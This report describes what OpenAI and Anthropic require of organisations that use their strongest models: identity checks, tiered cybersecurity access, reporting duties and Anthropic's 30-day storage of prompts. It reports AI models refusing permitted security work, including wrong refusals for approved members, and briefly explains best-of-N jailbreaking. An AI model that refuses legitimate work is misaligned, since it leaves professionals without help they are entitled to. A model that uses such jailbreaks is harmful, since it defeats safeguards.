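# Audit and Reporting Requirements for Users of Advanced AI

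## What users can be required to do, and why

Audit and reporting requirements for users of advanced AI are conditions that people and organisations must meet before or while using a powerful AI model. A company may have to prove its identity, describe its planned work, let the seller keep its prompts for a month, and warn the seller if somebody misuses its account. Some of these conditions come from legislation, but many of the newest come from contracts written by the companies that sell the models. Two of these companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), appear throughout.

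Here, a provider is a company that develops an AI model or sells access to it. An organisational user is a firm, public body or professional practice that uses a provider's model in its own work. The term for such a user in European Union law is "deployer".

### Duties on providers and duties on users

Much of the law on the strongest models, usually called frontier models, concerns providers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* describes such laws in California, New York and Illinois, which rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), "audit" means that outside experts get deep access to a developer's non-public information and check whether its claims about safety and security are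 accurate. An audit of a user instead examines things like a bank's login controls or a hospital's prompts.

Monitoring each query affects user privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*. The paper compares the main thresholds for frontier models, including the EU AI Act's line at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps spent on training), and finds that none of them covers what happens once people start using the model. Yet a good deal of a model's ability now appears only in use, when a customer gives it longer to reason, samples many answers or connects it to tools. Anyone who wants to govern that ability has to look at queries, which contain the user's own business, such as source code, client names and half-formed plans.

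A provider that has promised a regulator to limit misuse has a reason to pass some of that work on to its customers, so a law that never mentions users can still affect their contracts.

### The parts of a requirement

A requirement on users can have up to six parts. Few users meet all of them at once.

- Identity verification means checking that a person or organisation is who it claims to be, usually with official documents. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a scheme for security professionals, calls for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Know-your-customer rules, which began in banking, go a step further and make the business assess how risky each customer is.
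- An attestation is a formal statement by a user that something is true. Nobody has to check it at the time. Since 1 June 2026 OpenAI has made individual users of its most permissive cybersecurity models switch on stronger account security, but an organisation may attest instead that its own sign-on system resists phishing.
- Data retention is the storage of prompts and model outputs for a set period after the provider has answered a request. Its opposite is zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider keeps neither.
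- A reporting duty is an obligation to tell a provider or an authority about an event, a change or a suspicion. The contract terms in OpenAI's *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Romanian edition of an application page, contain all three. The customer must report material changes to what it wrote on the form, and must notify OpenAI immediately if it learns of, or reasonably suspects, unauthorised use of its credentials.
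- An audit is an examination of records, systems or conduct against a stated standard. The user, the provider, a third party or the state may carry it out. Providers sometimes rely on audits that already exist: for one of its higher tiers, Anthropic accepts an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report, both of them outside assessments of how a firm protects information, as part of an in-house team's evidence. A provider's employee who reads a customer's prompts to see whether they broke the rules is also doing a kind of audit, this time of conduct.
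- Sanctions give the other parts their force. The usual one is loss of access. OpenAI may suspend a customer without refund, demand more documents or go to court, and a false answer on the form counts as a material breach. The customer must also cover certain third-party claims if somebody uses its credentials in violation of the terms, and the ordinary cap on its liability does not apply.

Suppose a regional hospital finds ransomware on a workstation in its radiology department. The security team wants an AI model to analyze the ransomware, but the ordinary version of the model keeps refusing. So the team applies for vetted access, in which a provider unlocks restricted capabilities for users who pass checks and accept extra duties. The head of security photographs her passport and takes a selfie, and the hospital supplies its registration number. She signs a statement that everyone on the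 team logs in with a second factor and submits last year's outside audit of the hospital's security controls. The hospital agrees to let the provider store the team's prompts for 30 days, including any patient names in the infected files.

In March, someone uses a contractor's login at three in the morning from an unfamiliar country, and the hospital must tell the provider immediately. A week later, an analyst asks the model for a working attack on the hospital's own infusion pumps to learn whether the malware could have reached them. The request triggers a safety flag, an automated signal that a pattern of use may be misuse. A reviewer at the provider reads the exchange, cannot tell who owns the pumps, and suspends the team until the team proves it had permission to test them.

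The hospital is fictional, but each of its obligations has a close counterpart in the terms that OpenAI or Anthropic already uses. The reviewer has one too, since human review of automated safety flags is a default condition of membership according to the October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

### What triggers a duty

A duty can attach to the capability of the model or to the use that somebody makes of it.

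*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that access to the most capable systems always come with identity, logging and revocation, so that each access can be traced to an accountable party. The storage rule in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is also triggered by capability, since it applies to the company's strongest class of models and to future models of similar capability. A law firm that summarises leases with one of these models faces the same rule as a team that hunts for software flaws, unless the firm has an exemption.

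When a requirement is triggered by how AI is used, the strength of the model hardly matters. The EU's duties on employers who screen job applicants with AI work this way. The vetted-access schemes for cybersecurity depend on both the use and the model, since a user needs approval only for certain security work on certain models. Everyday code review on Anthropic's general models, for example, requires no application.

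Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, question the usual arguments for both capability-based (they say "model-based") and use-based rules. Supporters of capability-based rules say these put the compliance burden on developers and leave users free to apply the technology as they like. Supporters of use-based rules say theirs leave developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based rules can be just as burdensome, because compliance costs deter customers from adopting the technology, and that capability thresholds go out of date. They give the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would almost certainly have excluded OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models of the time at mathematics and coding. They would rather base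 frontier regulation on the developer's size, but that leaves open what should trigger a duty on a customer.

That division of burdens also fails when a provider writes the conditions. Anthropic's storage rule is triggered by a model's capability, yet it still burdens customers. A provider can also keep its trigger from going out of date by adding a new model to its list the day it launches, but customers can then no longer predict which future products will bring which duties.

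Neither trigger is clearly better for users. A capability trigger covers a lot of harmless work. A use trigger is narrower, but applying it requires finding out what users are doing, by asking them, monitoring them, or both.

### The basic case for such duties

The simplest argument for vetting users is that people with very different aims can send the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer who wants to fix a program or a thief who has got hold of someone else's. A provider that sees only the text can answer both or refuse both, and OpenAI concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have slowed down good-faith work for this reason. Knowing who is asking supplies some of the missing information, so vetting can let the provider allow work it would otherwise block.

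The same problem arises in biology, where the stakes are higher. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes tools that predict how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads. Vaccine developers want those predictions, and someone trying to design a worse variant would want them too.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the general version of a model needs to refuse the work. If it does, vetted access is a real gain for the professionals who get it. If the provider refuses too much, vetting partly restores access that careful users should have had all along, while requiring them to submit documents and have their data stored. The requests are ambiguous in both cases, but that does not settle which ones the general version should refuse.

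A second argument is that checking a user's identity at sign-up reveals little about how the account is used afterwards, and some misuse shows only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get through. Any one of them might look like a typing error. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also spread over several sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the case of stolen credentials, where the account belongs to a reputable, fully verified firm but the person using it does not work there. No sign-up check would catch that. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes nearly the same argument, with examples of people who probe safeguards repeatedly or disguise a threat as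 routine research.

Both companies have an interest in the rules they are defending, and they hold most of the evidence about actual misuse. Their reasoning does have outside support from *Magnet* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse, which describes harmful projects whose steps each look unobjectionable. That makes the argument sound, but it does not show how often such projects occur, and the frequency matters a good deal when the remedy is to store everybody's prompts.

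The duties also do not stop every attacker. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the current application page for its cybersecurity scheme, states that the company does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. Ansari reviewed twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on AI use. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but they are ready for use only where the organisation running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium skill. None of the twenty was adequate against a state-level operator. Models that anyone can download and run are another gap, because people can use them without going through a provider. Realistically, the duties make misuse harder for people of ordinary ability, while honest customers bear the burden whether or not an attacker ever tries.

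### Privacy and user autonomy

This burden has two components, though people often lump them together as "surveillance" or "control". A rule can keep one small and still leave the other large.

Privacy is control over who learns what about a person or organisation. User autonomy is a user's ability to choose and pursue lawful work without arbitrary interference from others or the pressure of being watched.

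Anthropic's storage rule can reduce the first and leave the second nearly intact. Take a manufacturer that used to have ZDR and now lets Anthropic keep its prompts for 30 days. By default no employee of Anthropic can read them, but a small group of approved reviewers may do so if, for example, the automated system flags something. The manufacturer has lost some control over who might see its designs. Its engineers can still ask the model everything they asked before. (If they start avoiding certain questions because of the storage, autonomy has suffered as well, though no rule told them to stop.)

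OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, previewed in August 2026, is the opposite case. It searches for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff never see the prompts. They see only a signal that gives the type of activity, and they may take action against the account based on that signal. A research team could therefore lose its access, and with it a month of legal work, without anyone having read its prompts. A customer that wants to appeal can choose to share the relevant content, so it may have to give up some privacy to regain its autonomy.

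The word "arbitrary" in the definition is important. Any rule limits somebody. A published rule with stated reasons and a route of appeal lets users plan around it, whereas a power to narrow or withdraw access at the provider's "sole discretion", a phrase that appears in both companies' terms, gives them less to go on. Anthropic at least ties that power to activity that violates its policies. RUSI_PLACEHOLDER

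### How a duty can expand

Some changes only tighten a duty for the people already under it. From 15 December 2026, for instance, the basic tier of Anthropic's programme will require phishing-resistant login methods instead of accepting any second factor. Expansion changes what the duty covers, and it can happen in six ways.

A duty can be extended to more users, as Anthropic's storage rule was to organisations with ZDR on 9 June 2026. It can also cover more capabilities, and that rule includes a clause for future models. It can require more data; for example, applicants to OpenAI's scheme must be willing to supply further information after they gain access. Records can be kept longer, and Anthropic already keeps flagged conversations beyond the 30 days. Records can also go to more recipients. Anthropic reviews every application for its highest tier with the US government, so a hospital or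 power company that applies is presumably describing its work to both.

The sixth way is to use records for a new purpose, and users may find this the hardest to notice because nothing on their side has to change. The form and storage period stay the same, but records that a provider collected to catch attackers are now used to train a model, settle a lawsuit or discipline an employee. On training, Anthropic has given its assurance that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will.

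Duties can be reduced along the same lines. After customers in regulated industries objected to the 30-day rule, Anthropic designed an alternative in which customers can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts and their staff receive the safety flags. Software still searches the stored data, but fewer outsiders can read it. In early December 2026 the alternative was not yet generally available, and eligible organisations were using the strongest models under a temporary exemption.

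## Vetted access to cybersecurity capabilities at OpenAI and Anthropic

The imaginary hospital's obligations came from two real programmes. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 and now runs it as Daybreak Trusted Access. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began around April. In both, the provider's general models refuse much security work, and customers who pass the checks get fewer refusals.

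Much of that work uses attack techniques for defence. With the owner's permission, penetration testers break into a system to find its weak points. Red teams go further and imitate a real adversary. Both may write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, and a criminal could use the same exploit unchanged.

### OpenAI's addendum, clause by clause

An organisation that joins accepts an addendum to its ordinary services agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Malay edition of the application page, includes the terms in English as they stood in August 2026. OpenAI has since renamed the form to match the Daybreak brand, and it may have revised the terms at the same time.

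The customer first guarantees that its answers on the intake form are "true and correct in all respects". Those answers identify the organisation and its main contact, describe its relationship with OpenAI and explain its planned security work. The customer must tell OpenAI if they change materially while it is using the programme. These are ordinary contract terms, but the same clause also makes it a material breach not to notify OpenAI in writing of any change to the information on the form, even an immaterial one. Read literally, this means a company that replaces its named contact without notifying OpenAI in writing has breached both the addendum and its main contract. OpenAI could pursue such a case, but presumably would not.

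The employee who signs declares that the answers are accurate to the best of her knowledge, after reasonable checks. The company guarantees their accuracy without that qualification, so an honest mistake can put it in breach even if the employee made reasonable checks.

Only the customer's own personnel may use the programme, and only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". A separate clause bans what OpenAI calls cyber abuse, including credential theft, malware and helping sanctioned entities. It makes exceptions for malware analysis, incident response, authorised testing and similar work, as long as the activity does not enable real-world harm, target live systems without permission or give "actionable assistance for abuse". The last condition is awkward for penetration testers because a working exploit is actionable by design. Whether it counts as abuse depends on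 who authorised the test and where the exploit ends up, and the customer bears the risk of misjudging either.

The fourth clause makes the customer responsible for everything done with its credentials, which include the organisation's ID, individual user IDs and API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach a model). The customer may give access only to staff who need it, and may not share or sell that access. It must immediately report unauthorised use, including any use outside the approved purposes, whether by its own employees or by people who steal credentials. For example, if a manager discovers that an engineer has been using the model to probe a competitor's website, the company must report it.

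The addendum has no safe harbour, meaning a promise to treat customers more leniently if they report promptly. OpenAI may take "any action it deems necessary, in its sole discretion" to protect its services or its business, including suspending access, demanding documents and attaching new conditions to further use. The clause sets no notice period and does not oblige OpenAI to give reasons. A customer that finds misuse by its own staff therefore has a commercial reason not to report it, even though the contract requires it to, which seems a poor design if OpenAI wants to hear about misuse early.

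The indemnity, the customer's promise to cover third-party claims, makes that worse. Only government bodies that cannot lawfully agree to it are exempt. It covers "any use" of the credentials in violation of the addendum, which seems to include use by an intruder. The ordinary liability cap does not apply to any part of the addendum, so the customer's liability for a false answer on the form is also unlimited. A large bank can absorb that risk, but a single claim might bankrupt a ten-person consultancy.

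None of the addendum's six clauses gives OpenAI an express right to inspect a customer, whether by visiting its offices, copying its logs or sending in an outside auditor. The addendum supplements a longer agreement, which may be OpenAI's standard one, a negotiated one or a version for Amazon's cloud, and a customer would have to check that agreement for an audit clause. In practice, OpenAI's power to demand documents achieves much of what a right of inspection would. For example, OpenAI could ask for the letter in which a client authorised a test and suspend the account until the letter arrived. The customer can refuse and lose access, which is still better for it than having to open its systems to an inspector.

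OpenAI also has a government version, Government Trusted Access for Cyber, whose extra terms mostly narrow the programme. Users must be doing defensive work for an approved government mission, a government environment or infrastructure that a government has validated as protected. A defence contractor may use it for that work but not to secure its own corporate network or develop a product. The terms prohibit offensive operations and phishing in general language, so it would be sensible for a team to ask OpenAI before sending fake phishing emails to a ministry's staff, even with the ministry's permission.

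### Blue and Red

Since August 2026 the programme has had two tiers. In the 30 November edition, OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for most security teams. It covers defensive tasks such as malware analysis, incident response and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Daybreak Red is for authorised attack work. After approval, an administrator still has to enable the tier for particular users or projects, and the user has to turn it on for the request.

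The tiers differ most on the newest models. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse less when Blue is switched on. On GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue members have the same safeguards as other customers, and only Red reduces them. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires Red, separate approval and a verified security set-up. Software that connects to it directly also needs a list of permitted network addresses.

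Individuals can apply only for Blue, although a few have access to Red as an exception. They also face some of the strictest login rules. According to OpenAI's set-up instructions, an individual must be at least 18, pay for a plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key. The account then stops accepting passwords and emailed codes. A member who loses every key and recovery code may be unable to get the account back.

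### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's programme has had three tiers since October. All three include the same models, among them Claude Mythos, the company's strongest for cybersecurity, but they differ in how much the safeguards block. The terms in early December 2026 were as follows.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Incident response, malware analysis, triage and validation of flaws | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
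| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls the applicant attests to | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least weekly | Phishing-resistant login; keys replaced at least weekly; company-domain accounts; company-controlled devices; outbound network controls; background checks | Everything in Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
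| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Phishing-resistant login uses a method, such as a hardware key, that works only on the genuine site, so a fake login page cannot capture anything useful. Outbound network controls restrict where a computer can send data.

Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and any request with stated malicious intent. Members must still follow its general usage policy, and safeguards on other subjects, such as biology, are unchanged.

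The seat limits allow fewer testers than they appear to, because every administrator of the organisation's developer account takes up a seat, even one who never tests anything. The remaining seats can go only to people on the team named in the application. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* warns that if the organisation exceeds the limit, its assigned workspaces lose access until it is back within it. Adding one person too many could therefore interrupt a whole team's testing.

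The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the kind of applicant. An in-house team has to show that its company takes security seriously. Either the cybersecurity section of an annual report or a paid bug bounty (a standing offer to reward outsiders who report flaws) that has run for a year is enough. The team also has to give its name, lead and approximate headcount, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide professional certificates, public work or a redacted test report. A government red team does not have to provide the evidence about its wider organisation. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

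Applicants only attest that they meet the requirements for background checks and device controls. Anthropic can enforce some of the technical rules through its own software, which keeps a workspace inactive until its settings comply, but it cannot use that software to verify that a tester has passed a background check. A tester who did not apply for access herself may also have to undergo a check because her employer wants an AI model to refuse fewer requests.

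Members of the programme must let Anthropic store prompts and outputs, unless their organisation already has an exemption for the strongest models. The exemption covers only internal work, which means security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, along with independent bug bounty research. Work for customers needs separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the member's staff run the model and the customer receives only reviewed results. It also accepts some defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

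The US government helps to review applicants for Specialized Access, which goes to a small group. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and describe the activities that they cannot carry out with Red Team Access. In its description of the programme, Anthropic does not name the agency involved or say whether the government can veto an applicant. It states in the October edition that it is working with the government "to expand the number of eligible organizations", in the US and abroad, which suggests that officials influence who qualifies. A European grid operator that applies might have to tell a foreign government which of its own defences it wants to test.

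### A small testing firm applies

A hypothetical penetration-testing firm in Leeds has nine employees, three years in business and a respectable website. It uses Claude on a Team plan and wants Red Team Access because Claude keeps refusing its requests for exploits. Its clients cannot obtain this access for it, since Anthropic expects an outside testing firm to apply in its own name.

An established firm can rely on one strong credential. It might belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, hold an accreditation from a body such as CREST, or have a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. The Leeds firm has none of these, so it must prove all of the following:

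- that it registered as a business at least a year ago
- that it publicly offers testing services
- that at least two of its testers hold certificates in offensive security, such as OSCP
- that it has done real work in the past twelve months, with a redacted contract, test report or client reference

Most competent small firms could probably meet these requirements. The certificates are the most likely obstacle, because many good testers never took the exams, and a firm with only one certified tester fails that requirement no matter how skilled its other testers are.

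The firm also has to disclose its legal name, address and registration number, what the team does and how it will use Claude, and identity details for the director who applies. Even a redacted test report may show how the firm works and what sort of client it has. Once the firm is using the programme, Anthropic also stores its prompts, which could include unpatched flaws in the systems it is testing.

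Red Team Access is available only on Enterprise plans and through the API, so the firm must give up its Team plan. Two of the nine testers work on their own laptops and will need company machines. Everyone needs a company-domain account, a phishing-resistant login and a background check, and the firm has to restrict where its testing computers can send data. The attestation requires the firm to replace its API keys at least weekly, but on the developer platform Anthropic requires API keys to be switched off in Red Team workspaces, so the firm's scripts will need another way to connect.

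Approval for Red Team Access by itself allows the firm to do security work only on its own systems, which excludes the penetration testing it sells to clients. To serve clients, the firm must register a managed service, explain how it runs and what clients receive, name a security contact and a company officer who signs off, and accept a partner addendum. Anthropic's October instructions also include six security commitments. The firm cannot edit or withdraw its application for the managed service after sending it. If the firm starts serving clients before it has approval, Anthropic may remove it from the programme.

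Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications in two weeks and on managed services applications in about one. If the firm applies for one after the other in that order, it will wait at least three weeks. Red Team reviews are running late because of high demand. The firm may receive Defense Access in the meantime if it qualifies. It should also reread its confidentiality agreements while it waits, since clients may object to a third party holding details of their weaknesses. The zero-data-retention exemption would not help with client work.

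An independent researcher who hunts for bugs in her spare time is approved faster and with far less paperwork, but only for Defense Access. She shows a government photo ID, may also have to take a selfie, describes her work and attests to basic login and key controls. Anthropic aims to answer in two days, and her independent bug bounty work counts as internal use, so she needs no second approval. She can ask Claude to validate a flaw she has found, but developing a full exploit requires the higher tier, which individuals cannot apply for.

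She might be able to get around this by forming a company. Anthropic's evidence list accepts a recent CVE credit in the firm's own name, with no stated minimum for the firm's age or number of staff. Her access to the same capability could therefore depend on whether she publishes her next discovery under her own name or her company's. She would still need a business account and all the other controls, and meeting the evidence requirements does not guarantee approval.

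OpenAI makes a similar distinction by keeping individuals in Blue. It seems less restrictive about the Leeds firm's client work, because members of its programme may test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission. They may not offer Daybreak itself to clients or build it into a product. OpenAI refers anyone who wants to do that to a separate partner programme.

### From pilot to tiers, February to December 2026

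OpenAI launched its pilot in February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. It later gave a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to participants such as US Bank and the security company Zscaler, and to American and British government institutes to test the model and its safeguards. By June OpenAI offered three levels of access: the ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for vetted defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for offensive testing. It introduced the Blue and Red names with GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

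OpenAI also tightened its login rules. Biometric Update's *Yubico touts proven security protection for OpenAI trusted access program* reported the June rule on account security. The next rule, set for 1 September, required individual members to use a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential held in a physical device. Those who did not comply would keep ChatGPT but drop back to standard model access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Yubico (2026), which sells such keys and had a bundle to promote, announced on 1 September that the rule had taken effect. However, OpenAI's own instructions give existing individual users until 1 October. New applicants may have had to comply first, or OpenAI may have extended the deadline.

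The benefits of Blue, the middle tier of access, also changed, though less obviously. In June, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-5.5, the programme's main general model. By late November, it did not reduce refusals on the GPT-6.2 models, where only Red does. A defender with Blue approval who still met every condition could therefore find that it no longer covered OpenAI's latest models. Between 21 and 30 November, however, OpenAI began reducing refusals on GPT-6 Astra for Blue users, but only in organisations with Red approval, which excludes individual applicants.

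Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April to let organisations search critical software for flaws before attackers could (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its...*). It began with roughly 50 invited partners. On 2 June the company added about 150 more from over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet security requirements (Anthropic, 2026, *Expanding Project Glasswing*). Many worked in power, water and healthcare.

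The Cyber Verification Program ran alongside Glasswing for ordinary applicants. It had one level of access and initially covered the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an early application form, excluded organisations with zero data retention. By July these organisations could join through a separate workspace with data retention switched on. In August Anthropic widened the programme as it opened up Mythos 5's security capabilities, and it set aside $35 million in usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The two programmes merged on 6 October, and Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without a new review for current models.

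The merger gave many more organisations a way to reach Mythos, but it also added requirements for some work. As late as 2 September, passing the single check unblocked "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty", according to Anthropic's approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). New applicants now need Red Team Access for pentesting and red teaming, which requires background checks and company-controlled devices. Existing members keep their old terms for the models they were already using. How far this is a tightening is debatable, since the new tiers unlock stronger models, and it is reasonable to ask more of people who use them. But a firm applying now that only wants the older models no longer has the lighter option.

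On 15 December, when Defense Access moves to phishing-resistant login, its members must also stop using static or long-lived API keys. Until then, keys may last up to seven days. Anthropic recommends replacing them with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through a system where it is already registered and receives a short-lived credential. This is fairly easy for a company with a cloud engineering team, but more work for a volunteer who maintains an open-source library and runs a few scripts. However, keys do leak, and a stolen key to a model that analyses malware is very valuable to an attacker.

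### Does vetting unblock legitimate work?

Approval from Anthropic unblocks some cybersecurity work, and probably a lot. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". However, the company's support pages list secure code review and searching for flaws in one's own source code as open to everyone, so developers are better off than that phrase implies. Professionals who analyse malware or validate exploits have much more to gain from approval.

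OpenAI's default safeguards have also become stricter. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests in one cybersecurity evaluation, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures do not measure how often the model refuses legitimate requests. Fortune warned that Astra might refuse those too, and reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had encountered such refusals. Stricter defaults make vetted access more valuable, but partly because it restores help that an earlier model would have given anyone.

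The best evidence of benefit comes from Glasswing, whose partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a republished Reuters report. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws had been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because the count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners.

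The reported figure is hard to dismiss, even if the true figure is no higher. But the partners were selected organisations with early access to an unusually strong model, and some would have found many of these flaws later anyway. Finding a flaw also does not fix it, and Anthropic itself describes verifying, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck. Most importantly, the count shows what a powerful model can do for defenders, but not that background checks or seat limits were necessary to achieve this, or that a small firm in the Defense tier gets similar results.

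The providers could reply that without vetting, these defenders would have had no access. Anthropic wrote in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. If that was right, the realistic alternative to vetted access was withholding the model, and the paperwork looks like a modest burden. This argument is good for the strongest models but weaker for routine work on models the company already sells to everyone, since it could also make the safeguards on those models more precise.

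Approved members still have some permitted work blocked. Anthropic tells members of every tier to expect some of these refusals while it refines its safeguards, and OpenAI says some safeguards can apply even with Daybreak Red. Neither company says how often permitted work is refused. A wrong refusal can matter a great deal in incident response, because it delays the analyst while the attacker is already inside the network.

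Slow reviews of access applications also harm security by both companies' reasoning, because they argue that defenders have little time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a limited window before advanced attack capabilities become widely available, and Anthropic predicted in June that many other developers would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In July, its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gave a target of two business days for every application. The target rose to seven business days in October. By December, it was back to two days for Defense Access but was two weeks or more for Red Team Access.

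Some applicants will not get access. In October Anthropic listed the factors that can count against an organisation. Its main business may be outside cyber defence, Anthropic may be unable to confirm its identity, or its legal environment may pose risks, such as somebody compelling it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that primarily serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on. OpenAI has a route for contractors on approved government work, but the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, noted that OpenAI has been tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. These grounds for caution are defensible, but they mean that an honest security firm in the wrong country may be unable to qualify, whatever evidence it sends.

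Cost is now less of an obstacle, at least for some. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. Subsidies can pay for a water company's usage and perhaps help it with set-up, but the company must still be eligible for access.

Both companies offer limited means of appeal, and Anthropic appears to have reduced its own. In July Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake and offered an appeal form. Its September approval email also linked to a form for reporting false blocks. The December version of the programme's support article mentions neither form. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, which helps a firm that forgot a document but not one that met the requirements the first time. OpenAI tells members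 with an unexpected block to contact its support team with the exact message, the time and a redacted description of the task. Neither company describes a way to appeal to an outside reviewer.

There are hardly any figures on how well vetted access works. Neither company appears to have published how many people and organisations have applied, what share it approved, how often it wrongly blocks approved members, or how many members it has removed for misuse. Glasswing's count of vulnerabilities is the only substantial measure of results, and there is no similar count of attacks that vetting prevented.

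## The 30-day storage rule for Anthropic's strongest models

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept every prompt customers send to its strongest models, and every answer, for 30 days, whatever the work is about. The rule is therefore harder to avoid than vetted-access programmes, which are voluntary and which a company that uses AI for contracts or spreadsheets has no reason to join.

### What changed in June

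Anthropic calls its strongest models Covered Models. It describes them as substantially more capable than earlier generations and as posing elevated risk if misused. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's current list, contains six models in three pairs. Anthropic designated Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, the 5.1 versions in August and the 5.2 versions in November. The two models in each pair share the same underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards, particularly on cybersecurity and biology, and is on general sale, while Mythos is available only to approved partners.

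Nothing changed for most customers, because Anthropic already stored the conversations of people on consumer plans and of businesses on its standard terms. The rule affected organisations with ZDR, which required Anthropic's approval. Even under ZDR, Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers (software that checks requests for signs of harm) and could store the content itself where the law required it or to combat misuse.

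These organisations could stay on older models and keep ZDR, or switch storage on and use the new ones. On Anthropic's own platform, they could switch storage on for a single workspace. But ZDR is unavailable in any workspace with access to a Covered Model, so a law firm that adds Fable to its main workspace seems to lose ZDR there for the older models too. Customers on Microsoft's cloud needed a separate subscription. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the stored text stays with the cloud company, which helps a customer that already trusts Amazon with its records and would rather not share them with Anthropic too.

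Anthropic keeps text for at least 30 days, and for longer if it is part of a safety investigation or if the law requires it. The stated purpose has shifted slightly. In June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gave it as "trust and safety purposes", the industry's usual term for catching people who break a service's rules. By July, Anthropic was storing the text "to support our safety work", which could also cover research into how models misbehave. The change may only have been tidier wording. Few customers probably noticed it, because it didn't require them to do anything.

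### The revision of 1 September

In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention. It also saw real risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

OpenAI did not adopt a similar rule, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which lets the customer keep ZDR. Without naming Anthropic, OpenAI said that some recent frontier models had required customers to let the provider retain sensitive content, and that this conflicted with many organisations' security obligations.

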